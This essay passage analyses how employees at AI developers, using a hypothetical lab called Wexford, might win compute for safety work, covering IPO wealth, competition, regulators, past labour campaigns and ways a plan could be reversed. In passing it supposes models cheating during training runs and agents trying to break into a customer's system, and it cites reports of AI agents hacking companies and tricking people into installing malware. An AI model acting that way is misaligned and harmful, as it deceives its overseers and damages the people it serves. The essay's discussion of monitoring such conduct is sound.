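Automation reduces the harm researchers can do to a company by leaving. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* argues that companies will replace or sideline their researchers simply because people, especially software experts, cost far more than AI. Society would also lose whatever oversight these people provided, such as telling journalists or the authorities about dangers. Anthropic already plans to automate its research, and Mowshowitz reads its stock market filing as claiming that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals.

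But automation may also make some safety work more valuable to the company. If thousands of AI agents do research at Wexford with few people watching, a monitoring system may be the only thing that catches a serious mistake. Suppose this raises the benefit from $120 million to $200 million while the loss staff can impose falls to $200 million. Managers would then need to see only a 20 percent chance of resignations, less than at the start. However, chips would also become more valuable because they would do work that once needed researchers, so giving up 10,000 of them would cost Wexford more.

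Safety researchers still seem to have leverage, since companies are paying enormous sums to hire researchers. *AI safety has 12 months left* claims that they already have none, which a commenter on the essay called "really, really false". Staff who expect to become less necessary should use their leverage soon, and ask for something that will still bind the company once it needs fewer of them.

#### Employee shares

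Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth a combined $232 billion. That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees will have far more than recent ones.

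A public revolt would now cost both employees and co-founders money. If it lowered the share price by 1 percent, the average employee would lose about $440,000. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*) and would lose more than $200 million. But the price has fallen much further without a staff revolt, from $111.50 at the start of trading to $88.30 two days later (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*), so investors might barely notice a 1 percent fall. The co-founders may not care much either, since they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares.

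Insiders still can't sell billions of their shares, so many employees have a strong reason not to upset investors. Once they can sell, they can resign and live on their savings, which should make a threat to leave more credible. On the day trading began, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many of them would leave. If they leave one at a time without asking for anything, managers will have to replace them but won't have a conversion plan to consider.

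Rich employees could also help pay for a plan. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for philanthropic uses for their money. One percent of the Anthropic employees' shares would be worth about $2.3 billion, enough to rent Wexford's 10,000 chips for more than eleven years. Managers would find it hard to refuse free safety work, though they might then spend less of the company's own money on it.

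The months before a listing may be the best time to submit a plan. The State of AI notes that a company can be legally liable for what it says about risks in its prospectus, the document that offers shares to investors. If employees had written that monitoring missed a specific danger, executives would have to consider whether to tell investors. A vague warning would achieve little, because Anthropic's filing already mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI's listing had reportedly slipped towards next year, so its staff may still have this opportunity.

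Votes will help Anthropic's employees less than money will. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. According to Mowshowitz, the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. If the trust chose directors who wanted more safety work, employees could help protect that choice by refusing to join the founders in overruling it.

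#### Rivals that do not slow down

A month's delay is more expensive if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, or about 13 percent a month. Mowshowitz still called this disappointing because the company had struggled against OpenAI and others. A delay that set all of this growth back by one month would cost roughly $650 million in revenue each month until the company caught up. This is an extreme case, because not every customer is waiting for the next model, but it helps explain why executives resist even short delays.

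Staff feel this pressure too. Coxon said that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. His former colleague Samuel Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, Nolan reported.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* uses the same pressure to argue against safety work itself ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). It argues that without regulation only cautious companies adopt safety measures and slow down, so a more reckless company ends up in the lead. This objection is serious for a nine-month delay at one company, but much weaker for a one-month delay, which would change the leader only in a very close race. An accident that good monitoring would have prevented could easily delay Wexford by more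 than a month.

Employees of several companies could reduce the problem by submitting the same plan at the same time. Wexford's managers would have less to fear from losing a month if they expected their rivals to lose one too. But each group would have to trust the others, and executives can quickly abandon a shared position. In February 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's limits on military use, then made his own deal with the Pentagon the same week, according to Frontier Voices' *Competition*.

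Longer delays would probably need government involvement. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments must prepare to slow down together before they need to, because if they wait, they will either fail to coordinate or do it by much worse means. A conversion plan could help by funding some of the tools this requires, such as ways to check how a rival is using its chips.

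#### Regulators and customers

A regulator or large customer can make a plan worth accepting even without threats from employees. If a bank made better monitoring a condition of a contract worth $150 million in profit, the benefit to Wexford would rise to $270 million, more than the cost. Staff would deserve less credit, but they could still influence who did the work and whether it included the research on supervising more capable models, which the bank has no reason to pay for.

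Investment analysts are starting to describe AI failures in similar terms. One warns in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that failures could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of trust among business customers. Lawmakers may add to these costs. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), three legislators called recent cases of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software "a warning shot to us all".

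Customers can also oppose safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. If a military customer cancelled a contract worth $100 million because of Wexford's new safeguards, the benefit would fall to $20 million, and managers would need to see a 55 percent chance of resignations. The drafters should therefore find out which customers want the work before submitting the plan.

### What earlier campaigns had and lacked

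The table lists five conditions that could help a campaign succeed. "Enforcement" means anything that made it hard for the other side to break its promise. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Campaign | Scarce staff | Unity | Ally with money or authority | Measurable demand | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen, 1957 | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | An earlier promise to allies | The government repeated that promise |
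| Lucas, 1976 | Not at the threatened plants | Partial | Ministers, who did not use their power | Partly | None | Fewer job losses, no new products |
| HDW Hamburg, 1978 | No | Yes | The city government | Yes | Votes on the board | Smaller cuts and more work on other products, for a few years |
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Partly | About 5% signed | None | Yes | None | The contract ended, and Google later dropped its weapons pledge |
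| Amazon, climate, 2019 | No | Partial | Some shareholders | Yes | Published emissions figures | Electric vans and renewable power, but higher emissions |
| Barnoldswick, 2020–21 | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | A ten-year guarantee | The plant stayed open |
| GKN Florence, 2021–26 | No | Yes | Local authorities, with too little money | Yes | None | No converted factory |
| OpenAI, Altman's return, 2023 | Yes | About 90% signed | Microsoft | Yes | Everyone could see whether he was back | He returned within days |
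| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2023–24 | Yes | One team | A director who lost his influence | Partly | None | Far less compute than promised |
| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | Partly | About 0.5% signed | None | Yes | None | Google signed the contract |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Yes | Up to 10% signed | Some executives | No | None | Endorsements from two companies |

Only the campaign to bring back Altman met all five conditions, and its supporters were not asking for any change in how OpenAI used its staff or chips. The Barnoldswick strikers had no powerful ally, but they could stop work that Rolls-Royce needed. At HDW, the votes on the board and the city's money made up for the company wanting fewer workers.

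A measurable demand achieved little on its own. The GKN workers and Google's employees in 2026 were clear about what they wanted. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a number and a public promise, but nobody could make the company keep to a yearly schedule. Eleven well-known campaigns are too few to rank the conditions, but the failures suggest that staff should look for an ally and a means of enforcement before they spend months refining a plan.

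Researchers at today's AI developers are scarce, and a substantial minority will sign their names to a statement about safety. They are less united on what to do about it. Their most useful ally would be a regulator, a large customer or a group of directors, and the four projects at Wexford would appeal to different allies. For example, a bank might want the monitoring, while a government might care more about stolen models.

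### How a granted plan could still fail

#### Relabelled budgets

Wexford's managers could move only 2,000 chips to safety work and still announce that they had raised it to 15,000, by reclassifying 8,000 chips' worth of existing research on making models follow instructions. The new budget table would show the shift the drafters wanted.

This is why team leaders have to list the tasks that will stop. If a training experiment on the list is still running in month four, the people who work on it will know. Managers can fairly easily deceive outsiders about a budget, but they could relabel most of this plan only if many of the 90 people who were supposed to change jobs kept quiet. Those people would also need a safe way to report what they saw, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made some employees doubt that they have one.

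A change in the number of research chips can weaken the plan without any relabelling. If Wexford doubles its research chips to 200,000 and keeps 15,000 on safety work, the safety share falls to 7.5 percent. If it cuts them to 60,000, a promise of 15 percent guarantees only 9,000 chips. The drafters should ask for 15 percent or 15,000 chips, whichever is larger.

#### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

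*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety researchers should not work at the leading developers, partly because methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers build and sell more capable ones. It adds that research on a model's dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to develop new ones.

This could easily happen at Wexford. Suppose the monitoring team catches training runs in which the model is cheating, and so saves 10 percent of the work on the next model. The remaining 486,000 chip-months take nine months on 54,000 chips, the same as before the plan. Wexford then has better monitoring and no delay. Managers would be delighted, but employees who supported the plan to gain more time would not have got it.

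The best answer is that a company with good monitoring is safer than one that develops equally capable models at the same speed without it. This is convincing for monitoring and theft protection, which mainly prevent harm, but less so for methods that make a model more useful, because customers will then give it more access and more important work. The drafters could address part of the problem by having Wexford agree in the plan not to release the model before month ten and to spend any time saved on further tests. That would again make the plan less attractive to managers, so the drafters would have to decide how much the extra month mattered to them.

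#### Reversal

Managers could also carry out the whole plan and later reverse it. Chips are easy to move back, and a year later the accident may no longer frighten anyone. Some of the sixty researchers who threatened to resign will have left by then, and AI may be doing the work of others. In effect, managers decide again at every budget round whether to keep the plan, usually with less to fear from their staff. Anthropic and Google have both withdrawn written safety promises, so a promise alone offers limited protection.

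The drafters can best protect the work by making it more useful to the company by the first review. If the monitoring has caught two agents trying to break into a customer's system, and the bank has written it into a contract, cancelling it will cost Wexford money even if all the drafters have left. They should therefore start with the projects most likely to show results within a year. The study of more capable models won't be one of them, and managers are likely to cut it first, although it may matter most in the long run.

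Some of the protection for that research would have to come from outside the budget process. Wexford could give an independent university group a three-year grant and guaranteed chip time, with a penalty for ending the contract early. It could also put the commitment in its published safety framework, or let staff elect a board member, an idea Brookings raises. That director would have only one vote, but could at least ask about the missing chips before the next model was finished.

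There will sometimes be good reasons to change the plan, such as a failed project or a better method that needs only half the chips. The drafters could let managers move chips between safety projects whenever they like, but require 90 days' notice to staff and a board vote before any chips go back to training.
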